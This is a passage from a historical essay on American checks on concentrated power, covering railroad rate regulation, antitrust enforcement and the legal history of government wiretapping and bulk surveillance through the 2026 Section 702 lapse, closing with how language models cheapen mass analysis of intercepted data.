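The Act dealt best with the lack of information about railroads. Every railroad had to post its rates in large type in every depot, give ten days' notice of an increase and file annual reports on its debts, earnings and wages. The commission could summon witnesses and demand account books. Anyone could complain to the commission, even someone the railroad had not directly harmed.

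The commission could not punish a railroad that ignored it. It could investigate, write a report and tell the company to stop, but if the company refused, the commission had to ask a federal court for an injunction. The Supreme Court's 1894 ruling in *Brimson* held that an agency could not fine or jail a witness who refused to answer. Witnesses also had a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. In 1892 the Court let a grain shipper refuse to tell a grand jury whether he had received illegal rates, so Congress passed a stronger immunity law the next year.

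### The rulings of 1897

For ten years the commission assumed that its power to declare a rate unreasonable included the power to set a reasonable one. In May 1894 it set maximum rates for six classes of freight from Chicago and Cincinnati to eight southern cities and towns. The railroads refused to comply. On May 24, 1897, eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that the commission had no power to set rates. Justice David Brewer wrote that judging a past rate was a judicial act but setting a future rate was a legislative one, and that Congress had to grant that legislative power in plain words. He quoted the laws of eleven states that had done so, with phrases such as "make and fix reasonable and just rates", and found nothing similar in the federal Act.

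This was a fair reading of the statute. But George Edmunds, a former senator who argued the commission's case, pointed out that telling a railroad to be reasonable without saying what was reasonable amounted "only to a moral lecture." A railroad ordered to stop charging 50 cents could charge 49 and wait for another lawsuit.

The second defeat came on November 8, in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co.* The board of trade in Troy, Alabama, had complained in June 1892 that a railroad charged 47 cents per hundred pounds to carry cotton from Troy to the Atlantic ports but only 40 cents from Montgomery, 52 miles farther away. The Montgomery cotton passed through Troy on its way. The commission ruled for Troy in 1893, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads. It held that competition at Montgomery could make the "circumstances and conditions" different enough to justify the higher rate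 in Troy. Since competition was the usual reason for such rates, the ruling left little of the ban. Troy's case took more than five years, compared with 55 days for the steel companies' successful case in 1952.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented alone in both cases, wrote that the Court had left the commission without "authority to do anything of an effective character." Gordon (1986), in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, reports that the commission won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. Railroads learned to withhold evidence from the commission and produce it in court, where judges could reexamine the facts. Congress shares the blame with the Court, because the Act made the commission's findings only *prima facie* evidence, which a court accepts until someone rebuts it. Gordon mistakenly says that the Act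 made the findings conclusive, and blames the Court for ignoring that language.

Judicial independence helps courts block new power, including the new public power needed to control private power. Life tenure helped judges protect steel companies in 1952 from a president who had exceeded the law, but it also helped judges in the 1890s protect railroads from a regulator that Congress had created.

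### The Hepburn Act

Congress first targeted rebates with the Elkins Act of 1903, which made both the railroad and the shipper liable, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. Railroads then began raising their rates, which the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Hepburn Act* attributes to rising costs and the need for new capital. Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to let the commission set rates, and Representative William Hepburn of Iowa introduced the bill in January 1906. The House passed it 346 to 7 on February 8, according to Voteview's *59th Congress > House > Vote 13*.

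The Senate took three more months. Railroad allies attached one amendment after another, as the National Archives' *Hepburn Rate Bill* recounts. They mainly wanted broad judicial review, which would have let judges keep substituting their own view of a fair rate for the commission's. Roosevelt's party controlled the Senate, but its leaders were so hostile to the bill that Benjamin Tillman, a Democrat who was not on speaking terms with Roosevelt, managed it on the floor. The compromise let courts review the commission's orders but did not specify how strictly. The final Senate vote on May 18 was 71 to 3, according to Voteview, and Roosevelt signed the Act on June 29.

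The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Interstate Commerce Commission set a maximum railroad rate after a complaint and a hearing. The commission chose when each order took effect, at least thirty days after issuing it, and a railroad that disobeyed owed $5,000 for each day. Before the Act, the commission had to sue to make an order binding. Now the railroad had to obey unless it persuaded a judge to suspend the order, so delay no longer automatically favored the company. The Act also covered oil pipelines, express companies and sleeping cars, and banned most free passes.

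Judges kept a good deal of power. The Hepburn Act did not define a reasonable maximum rate, so courts applied the rule of *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) that a company was entitled to a fair return on the value of its property, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*. But in 1910 the Supreme Court said it would not overturn an order merely because it thought the commission had acted unwisely. That year Congress also let the commission suspend rate increases before they took effect and removed the phrase about similar circumstances on which Troy had lost its case. In February 1911 the commission refused general rate increases to the eastern and western railroads. Federal control of rates had become effective in 1906, 19 years after the first Act and 29 years after *Munn*.

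### One body with three kinds of power

The commission came to combine powers from all three branches. It investigated railroads and could open a case on its own initiative, like a prosecutor. It heard evidence and decided who had broken the law, like a court. In 1897 Brewer described its powers as "partly judicial, partly executive and administrative, but not legislative", and he counted setting future prices as legislation. The Hepburn Act gave the commission that power in 1906.

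Defenders of the commission could answer Madison's warning about tyranny by saying the commission held only part of each branch's power. It regulated one industry, Congress could rewrite its statute or cut its budget, the Senate confirmed its members, and courts reviewed its orders. In an early case about a Kentucky and Indiana bridge company, also on OpenJurist, a federal court stressed that the commission was not a court because its findings were not final. This defense weakened as Congress gave the commission more power and judges deferred to it more.

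The practical case for combining the powers was strong. Railroads filed thousands of rates and changed them constantly, so Congress could not vote on each one. A judge who saw one dispute at a time could not easily tell how changing the Atlanta rate would affect Birmingham. A permanent staff could learn the business and act between sessions of Congress. But the same commissioners could accuse a company and then judge it, and voters had no direct way to remove them. Congress copied the design to regulate trade, broadcasting and securities, which extended the argument from railroad rates to much of the federal government.

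### The Sherman Act

Railroad regulation did not cover the other large monopolies. In the 1880s competing producers of oil, sugar and whiskey began placing their shares with a single group of trustees in each industry, who ran the companies as one. Congress responded with the Sherman Antitrust Act of July 2, 1890, which passed the Senate 52 to 1 and the House 242 to 0. The act prohibited combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolize. Unlike the railroad law, it created no commission. The attorney general could prosecute offenders or ask a court to break up a combination, and injured competitors could sue for three times their losses.

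Enforcement was not vigorous, despite the near-unanimous votes. In 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company bought four Philadelphia refineries, including E. C. Knight, and gained control of about 98 percent of the country's refining capacity. The government sued to cancel the purchases. On January 21, 1895, the Supreme Court ruled against it, eight to one. The Court held that Congress could regulate only commerce, and that refining sugar was manufacturing, which was for the states to control. But New Jersey had already changed its law to let one corporation own others, and companies from other states could incorporate there.

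The attorney general, Richard Olney, was a former railroad lawyer who had not wanted to bring such cases. He wrote privately that he had declined to prosecute under "a law I believed to be no good." A check that relies on an executive officer to bring cases can fail when that officer opposes the law. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904.

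The Court was more willing to apply the Act to railroads, whose business was plainly commerce. In 1897 it ruled five to four against an association of railroads that fixed rates west of the Missouri River. A larger case began in March 1902, when Roosevelt's attorney general sued the Northern Securities Company. The banker J. P. Morgan and the railroad owner James J. Hill had formed the company in November 1901 to hold the shares of two competing lines, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific. Morgan went to the White House and suggested that their representatives settle the matter, but Roosevelt refused.

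On March 14, 1904, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Northern Securities Company, which controlled the Great Northern and Northern Pacific railroads, was illegal. The decree barred the company from voting the railroads' shares or collecting their dividends. The company distributed the shares to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings, so James J. Hill and J. P. Morgan remained powerful in both railroads. The two railroads merged in 1970 with the permission of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

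Standard Oil was a harder target, since it had refined around 90 percent of the country's oil at its height. From 1902 to 1904, the journalist Ida Tarbell published a long history of its methods, and in 1906 the federal Bureau of Corporations reported that it was still getting secret railroad rates. The government sued that November. On May 15, 1911, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order breaking the company up and gave it six months to comply. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that the Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade. Harlan objected to this part of the reasoning because he thought it gave judges a power that Congress had withheld.

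Standard Oil split into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the old company, received about a quarter of each new one and became much richer as their shares rose. The breakup did not quickly produce competition, because the new companies had the same owners and mostly sold in separate regions. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two thirds as new oil fields opened in Texas and elsewhere. The Sherman Act took 14 years to stop a major merger and 21 to break up the most famous monopoly. It divided companies more effectively than it reduced their owners' wealth and influence.

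### Did the railroads capture their regulator?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) that railroad managers were among the most consistent supporters of federal regulation, disputing the older account that these laws brought private power under public control. In his account, managers wanted regulation because their price-fixing agreements kept collapsing when members cheated. A federal ban on rebates would also protect them from their largest customers, and one commission in Washington was easier to deal with than dozens of hostile states. Lawyers for the Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft the Elkins Act. In 1892, before he became attorney general, Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal."

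The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Companies in a regulated industry have a lot at stake in each decision, so they pay for lawyers, lobbyists and campaigns, while each customer loses too little to follow the proceedings. Regulators and legislators therefore hear mostly from the industry and come to serve it, a process now called regulatory capture. Stigler tested this on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railroads specialized in long trips, on which trucks competed less.

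Kolko's evidence shows that some railroads wanted some regulation, but it does not show that they got what they wanted. The 1887 Act banned pooling, the protection from competition they most wanted. Railroad interests and their Senate allies fought the Hepburn bill hard (Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, *Railroad Regulation*). The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission then deprived the railroads of investment by keeping rates too low as costs rose. If he is right, the commission failed seriously, but by harming the industry rather than being captured by it. Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast (1989) concluded that the 1887 Act was a bargain that helped both railroads and short-haul shippers at the expense of long-haul shippers.

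Capture describes the commission's later history much better. In 1920 Congress let the commission approve pooling and set minimum rates, which prevented railroads from undercutting each other. In 1935 it put interstate trucking under the commission, which spent decades limiting how many new truckers could enter the business. In 1948 Congress exempted railroads' joint rate-setting from the antitrust laws, over Truman's veto. By then the railroads still followed the commission's work closely, but most shippers and farmers no longer did. Congress largely freed railroads and truckers from rate control in 1980, and it abolished the commission at the end of 1995.

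## Electronic surveillance, from wiretaps to bulk collection

In 1861, marshals had to walk into telegraph offices to collect a year's worth of telegrams, and the clerks saw what they took. An agent can tap a telephone by attaching a wire to the line outside the house. The people talking have no way to notice the tap, and they cannot sue over it if they don't know about it. For most of the past century, checks on electronic surveillance have therefore begun with a leak, a burglary or a prosecutor's admission in court.

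### Olmstead and the telephone

In 1924 federal agents enforcing Prohibition tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant turned large-scale liquor smuggler. They attached wires in the basement of his office building and in the streets near his partners' homes. They listened for months without a warrant, although wiretapping was a crime in Washington State.

The Supreme Court upheld Olmstead's conviction, five to four, in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the agents had not entered anyone's property or taken any physical thing, so their wiretapping was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. He added that Congress could pass a law to protect the privacy of telephone calls. Unlike the telegraph companies of 1861, the telephone companies sided with their customers and filed a brief against wiretapping.

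Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. The Court had protected sealed letters since 1878, and he saw no difference between a letter and a phone call, except that a wiretap also intercepts everyone who calls the suspect. He expected technology to improve until the government could reproduce private papers in court "without removing papers from secret drawers."

In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress barred anyone from intercepting a message and divulging its contents without the sender's permission. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that this rule covered federal agents, so prosecutors could not use wiretaps as evidence. Two years later, the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up on what they overheard.

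This looked like an effective check nine years after *Olmstead*, but Justice Department lawyers argued that the Act prohibited interception only when the contents were also divulged, and that an agent who passed a transcript to another official had not divulged anything. On this reading, agents could listen freely as long as nobody used the results at trial. Excluding evidence therefore restrained only investigators who wanted a conviction.

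Attorney General Robert Jackson stopped the FBI's wiretapping in March 1940, but Franklin Roosevelt overruled him in a confidential memorandum on May 21. Roosevelt was convinced that the justices had not meant *Nardone* to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation." He authorized taps on suspected spies and subversives, but told Jackson to keep them to a minimum and limit them to foreigners as far as possible. Under the scheme Jackson set out twelve years later in his steel case opinion, Roosevelt's power was at its weakest here because Congress had prohibited what he was ordering.

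Roosevelt's limits lasted six years. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked Harry Truman to renew the authorization, quoting the memorandum without the sentence that contained the limits and adding "domestic security" as a reason for wiretapping. Truman approved the request.

### The warrant rule of 1967 and the Keith case

The Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* (1967), 39 years after deciding it. FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles that Charles Katz used to phone in illegal bets. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for a 7–1 majority that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Courts still use the test supplied by Justice John Marshall Harlan, grandson of the dissenter in the railroad cases, which is whether a person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

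Congress turned the ruling into a procedure in the Wiretap Act of 1968. An investigator must show a judge probable cause to suspect one of a list of crimes, and must explain why ordinary methods would not work. The order lasts up to thirty days. Afterward, usually within ninety days, the target receives notice of the tap, which gives someone outside the government the knowledge needed to sue. But Congress stated that the Act did not limit whatever constitutional power the president had to protect the country against foreign enemies or violent overthrow.

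Richard Nixon's attorney general, John Mitchell, relied on that sentence to tap American radicals without warrants. Prosecutors admitted this when they charged three men with conspiring to bomb a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Judge Damon Keith ordered them to give one defendant the records of his calls. On June 19, 1972, the Supreme Court upheld Keith's order, eight to zero. Justice Lewis Powell, whom Nixon had appointed, wrote that officials who investigate dissenters should not be the only ones who decide when to wiretap them. The government dropped the prosecution rather than disclose the records. Powell left open whether the president needed a warrant to spy on foreign powers and their agents, and presidents continued to do so without one.

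### What the Church Committee found

On March 8, 1971, burglars took more than a thousand documents from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One document contained the word COINTELPRO, the name of a program the FBI had begun in 1956 to disrupt the Communist Party and later extended to civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the CIA had been spying on the antiwar movement. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led the committee that did so.

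The committee documented how the FBI had treated Martin Luther King Jr. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a tap on King's telephone in 1963, and agents hid microphones in King's hotel rooms, all without court approval. In 1964 the bureau sent King a recording with an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications, and its predecessors ran two other programs. Under SHAMROCK, which began in August 1945, three telegraph companies handed over copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. The companies' executives worried about its legality and asked for assurances. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave them some in 1947, saying he spoke for Truman. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Under MINARET, which ended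 in 1973, the agency searched its intercepts for more than a thousand Americans on a watch list, many of them active in civil rights or antiwar groups. Documents released in 2013 showed that Senator Church himself had been on the list.

A Democratic Senate was investigating agencies under a Republican president, Gerald Ford, which fits the argument that parties do the checking. But the committee's findings had bipartisan support and were equally damaging to Democratic presidents. Church warned on television in August 1975 that "no American would have any privacy left" if a government ever turned the NSA's equipment on the country.

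Congress answered with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which passed the Senate 95 to 1. Jimmy Carter signed it on October 25, 1978. It required a court order for national security wiretaps inside the United States and made the statutory procedures the only legal way to conduct them. A president who bypassed those procedures would again be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

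### How the FISA court works

The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its eleven members are ordinary federal trial judges whom the chief justice selects, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An application for an order against one target goes through these steps:

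1. An agent describes the target and swears to the facts suggesting that the target is a foreign power or works for one. The agent also proposes rules for limiting what the government keeps about Americans.
2. The attorney general or a senior deputy approves the application, and Justice Department lawyers send a draft to the court.
3. The court's own attorneys look for weak points. The Justice Department may then add facts, narrow the request or drop it.
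4. One judge considers the application and hears only from the government. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the telephone or account in question.
5. The judge grants, changes or denies the order. The government can appeal to a three-judge review court and then to the Supreme Court.

The target of foreign intelligence surveillance normally does not find out about it unless prosecutors use the results in court. Since 2015, judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have appointed outside experts to argue for privacy in some cases that raise new legal questions.

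From 1979 through 2012, the government submitted about 34,000 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which denied 11. Critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the totals left out changes made before the final filing. He had counted those changes for three months and found substantive ones in about 24 percent of cases.

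In 2025, the court changed or refused about 3 percent of applications by one count and 39 percent by another. The Department of Justice counts final applications, and by its count the court approved 250 requests for electronic surveillance and modified eight. The federal courts' administrative office counts proposed applications and includes physical searches. By its count, the court received 257, granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely.

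The higher figure is good evidence that the court's staff read the applications, but little evidence that the facts in them are true, because nobody at the hearing has an interest in contradicting the government. In 2016 and 2017 four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

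### The program of 2001 and the refusal of 2004

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency listened to international calls and read emails when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. It also collected records of Americans' calls and internet messages in bulk, showing who had contacted whom, when and for how long. Several telephone companies cooperated, as the telegraph companies had in 1861 and 1945.

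Bush's lawyers argued that Congress had authorized the program when it voted in September 2001 for military force against those responsible for the attacks. If they were right, Bush's power moved from the weakest of Jackson's categories to the strongest. The argument was weak, because FISA already had a wartime clause that allowed surveillance without a court order for only fifteen days after a declaration of war.

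The program came up for renewal about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. In early 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who headed the office that tells the executive branch what the law permits, concluded that he could not defend parts of the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the certification. On the evening of March 10, two senior White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature. Ashcroft also refused and told them that Comey was in charge.

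Bush renewed the program the next day with his own counsel's signature instead. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, eight months before a presidential election. Bush met with Comey and Mueller on March 12 and agreed to changes. Within weeks he stopped the bulk collection of internet records.

The courts had not ruled on the program, and only a few members of Congress knew about it. Bush backed down because officials he needed would not cooperate, and their resignations would have been hard to explain in public. But most of the program continued, and the collection of internet records resumed after about four months, when a FISA court judge approved it under a different law in July. The public did not learn of the warrantless wiretapping until December 2005, when James Risen and Eric Lichtblau described it in the *New York Times*. Their editors had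 held the story for more than a year at the administration's request.

### Bulk phone records and Snowden

In May 2006 the FISA court also approved the bulk collection of telephone records. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's call records were relevant, since a search through all of them might turn up a terrorist's contacts. The court accepted this argument without writing an opinion on it, and did not publish one until 2013.

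The judges did supervise the program. In 2009 Walton learned that the NSA had been checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard. He wrote that a central part of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the agency seek permission for most searches. But the court learned of the violations only because the government reported them, and the public knew none of this at the time.

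Secrecy also kept the question out of ordinary courts. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the NSA had a database of domestic calls, but nobody could prove it held their records. In February 2013, in a case about a different program, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers and journalists could not challenge surveillance they only suspected. In March, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

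On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a FISA court order that told Verizon to hand over its customers' call records daily. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had copied it along with a large number of other documents, many of which concerned legitimate spying on foreign governments. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he remains in Russia. The published order let the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, prove that the government had its records, and it sued on June 11.

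On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The judges called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". They did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was already debating the law. Section 215 expired on June 1, so members who wanted to keep it had to bargain. Congress enacted the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, according to U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The Act left the records with the telephone companies and required a court order for specific searches. Bulk collection under Section 215 ended that November.

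Ending the bulk collection of phone records seems to have done little harm to counterterrorism. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

### Location records, from Carpenter to Chatrie

Congress had to settle the phone records question partly because the Constitution did not seem to cover it. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people who give information to a bank, telephone company or other business take the risk that it will reach the government. Under this third-party doctrine, investigators needed no warrant for bank statements or lists of dialed numbers. But mobile phone companies also receive records of where their customers have been.

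The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, the FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of store robberies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that such records reveal too much about a person's life and nobody really chooses to share them.

Meanwhile, police used location data to identify people who had been near a crime. They drew a virtual boundary, or geofence, around the scene and made Google produce data on every phone that had been inside it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The U.S. Supreme Court considered one such warrant in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police asked for anonymous data on phones within 150 meters over one hour. They narrowed the list in two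 further steps and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

The Court held on June 29, 2026, that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan rejected the argument that two hours of data were too little to matter. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 meters, roughly every two minutes, and could show which floor it was on. She also reasoned that users did not give up their rights by turning the feature on, since Google kept prompting them to do so and warned Android users that their devices would not otherwise "work correctly". Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result on different grounds, treating the records as Chatrie's own papers, which Google merely held for him. Under that reasoning, the marshals in 1861 would also have needed a warrant for the telegrams.

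Three justices dissented. Samuel Alito argued that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because courts admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. He also noted that Google had already ended the practice. In July 2025 it moved location histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees with Alito about Chatrie's prospects but considers the ruling important, since many other apps still store locations. The Court did not decide whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid. Google's engineering decision ended the largest use of the technique a year before the ruling, and another company could easily reverse a similar decision.

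### Section 702 lapses, but the collection continues

After the *Times* exposed Bush's program, Congress put the interception of messages under the FISA court's supervision, but with weaker rules than those of 1978. Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures to the court for choosing foreigners abroad as targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. The court does not approve individual targets. Once it approves the procedures, the agencies can make American communications companies cooperate for up to a year. There are nearly 350,000 targets, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). When a target exchanges messages with an American, the American's messages also go into the database, which the FBI can search by the American's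 name without a warrant.

Searching the database for Americans' messages without a warrant is the most disputed part of the program. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argues that agencies should not need permission again to look at information they collected lawfully. Intelligence officials add that warrants would slow investigations of terrorism and espionage. Supporters of a warrant answer that the government could not legally have collected an American's messages this way by targeting that person. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that a search of the database is a separate event from the collection under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's searches for one US resident had violated the amendment, but still admitted the evidence.

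The record of misuse is long. In April 2022 the FISA court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for racial justice protesters, suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Opponents of a warrant rule sometimes cite the Page case to argue that a judge's approval achieves little. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter article, Locke Step answers that the inspector general could count the errors about Page only because an agent had sworn to them in writing, whereas an agent who searches the database leaves only a log entry.

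In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tie vote, 212 to 212. Congress instead renewed Section 702 for two years and required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or attorney and write a justification before searching the data for an American. Such searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to Newsday (2025). Some of the drop may be due to what the agencies counted. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court reportedly found that analysts had been using filters to reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic of the program argues that neither the audits nor the annual totals included these searches.

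The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection. The law required the administration to release the ruling or a summary by September 13. It had released neither by late October, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Congress was deciding whether to renew the program while the public could not read the court's latest findings about it.

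Congress failed to renew Section 702, which expired on June 12. In April, House leaders lost votes on a five-year and an 18-month extension because privacy-minded Republicans joined most Democrats in opposing them, and Congress passed two short-term extensions instead. The House approved a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, but attached an unrelated ban on a digital dollar. On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Trump had meanwhile made Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the law while Pulte held the post, and on June 11 the House rejected a final short-term extension by 198 to 218.

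Collection continued after the lapse because a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, in this case on March 17, 2027, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Defense One (2026) reported doubts about whether the agencies could add new targets and whether companies would keep complying, though the government can ask the FISA court to compel a company. It did so after an earlier law lapsed in 2008, when Yahoo resisted and lost. In November 2026 the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. An expiry date can force a vote, but a one-year court order delayed much of the effect of this one by nine months.

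As of early December, Congress had not restored Section 702. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director have asked it to, but members disagree over whether to put the extension in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The dispute divides both parties, so party loyalty explains it poorly. Democrats won both houses in November, but two of the most active supporters of a quick renewal are Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Wyden has never felt so close to winning real reform.

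If nothing passes by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order that would authorize the surveillance if necessary. A president who used such an order to authorize domestic wiretapping covered by FISA would be acting against the Act's exclusivity rule, as Bush did in 2001.

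### Data that agencies buy

An agency can avoid much of this law by buying data. Many phone apps sell their users' locations to data brokers, which combine and resell them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits telephone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it allows them to pass many records to private buyers, and it mostly does not cover brokers. By 2018 immigration and border agencies were buying location data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought, and the NSA has acknowledged buying Americans' internet records.

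*Chatrie* did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment restricts government purchases of location data. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", and an agency that buys data from a willing seller does not demand it. But if people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their location, it is odd that the government can get around it by buying the data. A court could accept either argument, but a plaintiff would first have to learn that an agency had bought the data.

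No federal statute generally requires a warrant for these purchases. The House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 for a bill that would have banned many of them, but the Senate never took it up. The newer Surveillance Accountability Act has been in the House Judiciary Committee since April 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. Intelligence agencies have their own guidelines, which a later administration can rewrite. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own police, but states cannot impose such limits on federal agencies.

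### How long the checks took

| Practice | First use | Who exposed it | First effective check | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps in criminal cases | 1924, in the Olmstead investigation | Prosecutors, who used them at trial | Wiretap Act, 1968 | 44 |
| National security wiretaps | 1940 | Prosecutors in the Keith case and the Church Committee | FISA, 1978 | 38 |
| Copying of international telegrams (SHAMROCK) | 1945 | The Church Committee and reporters | The NSA ended it during the inquiry, 1975 | 30 |
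| Interception of messages outside FISA | 2001 | Officials who spoke to the *New York Times* | Section 702, 2008 | 7 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | *USA Today*, then Snowden | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | 14 |
| Geofence searches | 2016 | Police, in warrant applications | *Chatrie*, 2026 | 10 |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans | 2008 | Declassified court rulings and Snowden | No warrant rule yet | 18 so far |
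| Purchased location data | By 2018 | Reporters and Wyden's inquiries | No federal warrant rule yet | At least 8 so far |

The starting dates mark the first use by federal agents in the cases described here, except for geofences. Police had tapped telephones since the 1890s. The label "effective" also overstates some of the checks. In 2008 Congress mostly legalized what Bush had done and added supervision, and *Chatrie* may leave police free to use geofences with a better warrant. Even so, checks on digital surveillance have come faster than those on the telephone, taking 7 to 14 years rather than 30 to 44. Congress and the courts could build on FISA and *Katz*, and a single person could now copy thousands of secret documents.

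### What AI changes

The government has often held more messages than it could read. In 1861 the prosecutor in New York had some 250,000 telegrams and nobody to go through them. At a minute each, one reader would have needed about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. A current language model can read them all in a few hours at most, for less than $100 at commercial prices. It can also translate them, summarize each sender's opinions and list which people seem to know each other. Older software could search for a name or a keyword, as the NSA did in the 1960s with telegrams on magnetic tape, but an official had to know what to search for and an analyst had to read the results.

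The cost of paying analysts protected most people in practice, though it was never a legal protection. The civil liberties groups that oppose a quick renewal of Section 702 wrote in November 2026 that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyze Americans' data. Purchased records make this easier still, and so would the Trump administration's effort to pool federal agencies' files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to use a term in its contract to keep the Pentagon from using them for mass surveillance of Americans. Little is public about how far the intelligence agencies have applied such models to Americans' messages, so it is hard to say how much has already changed.

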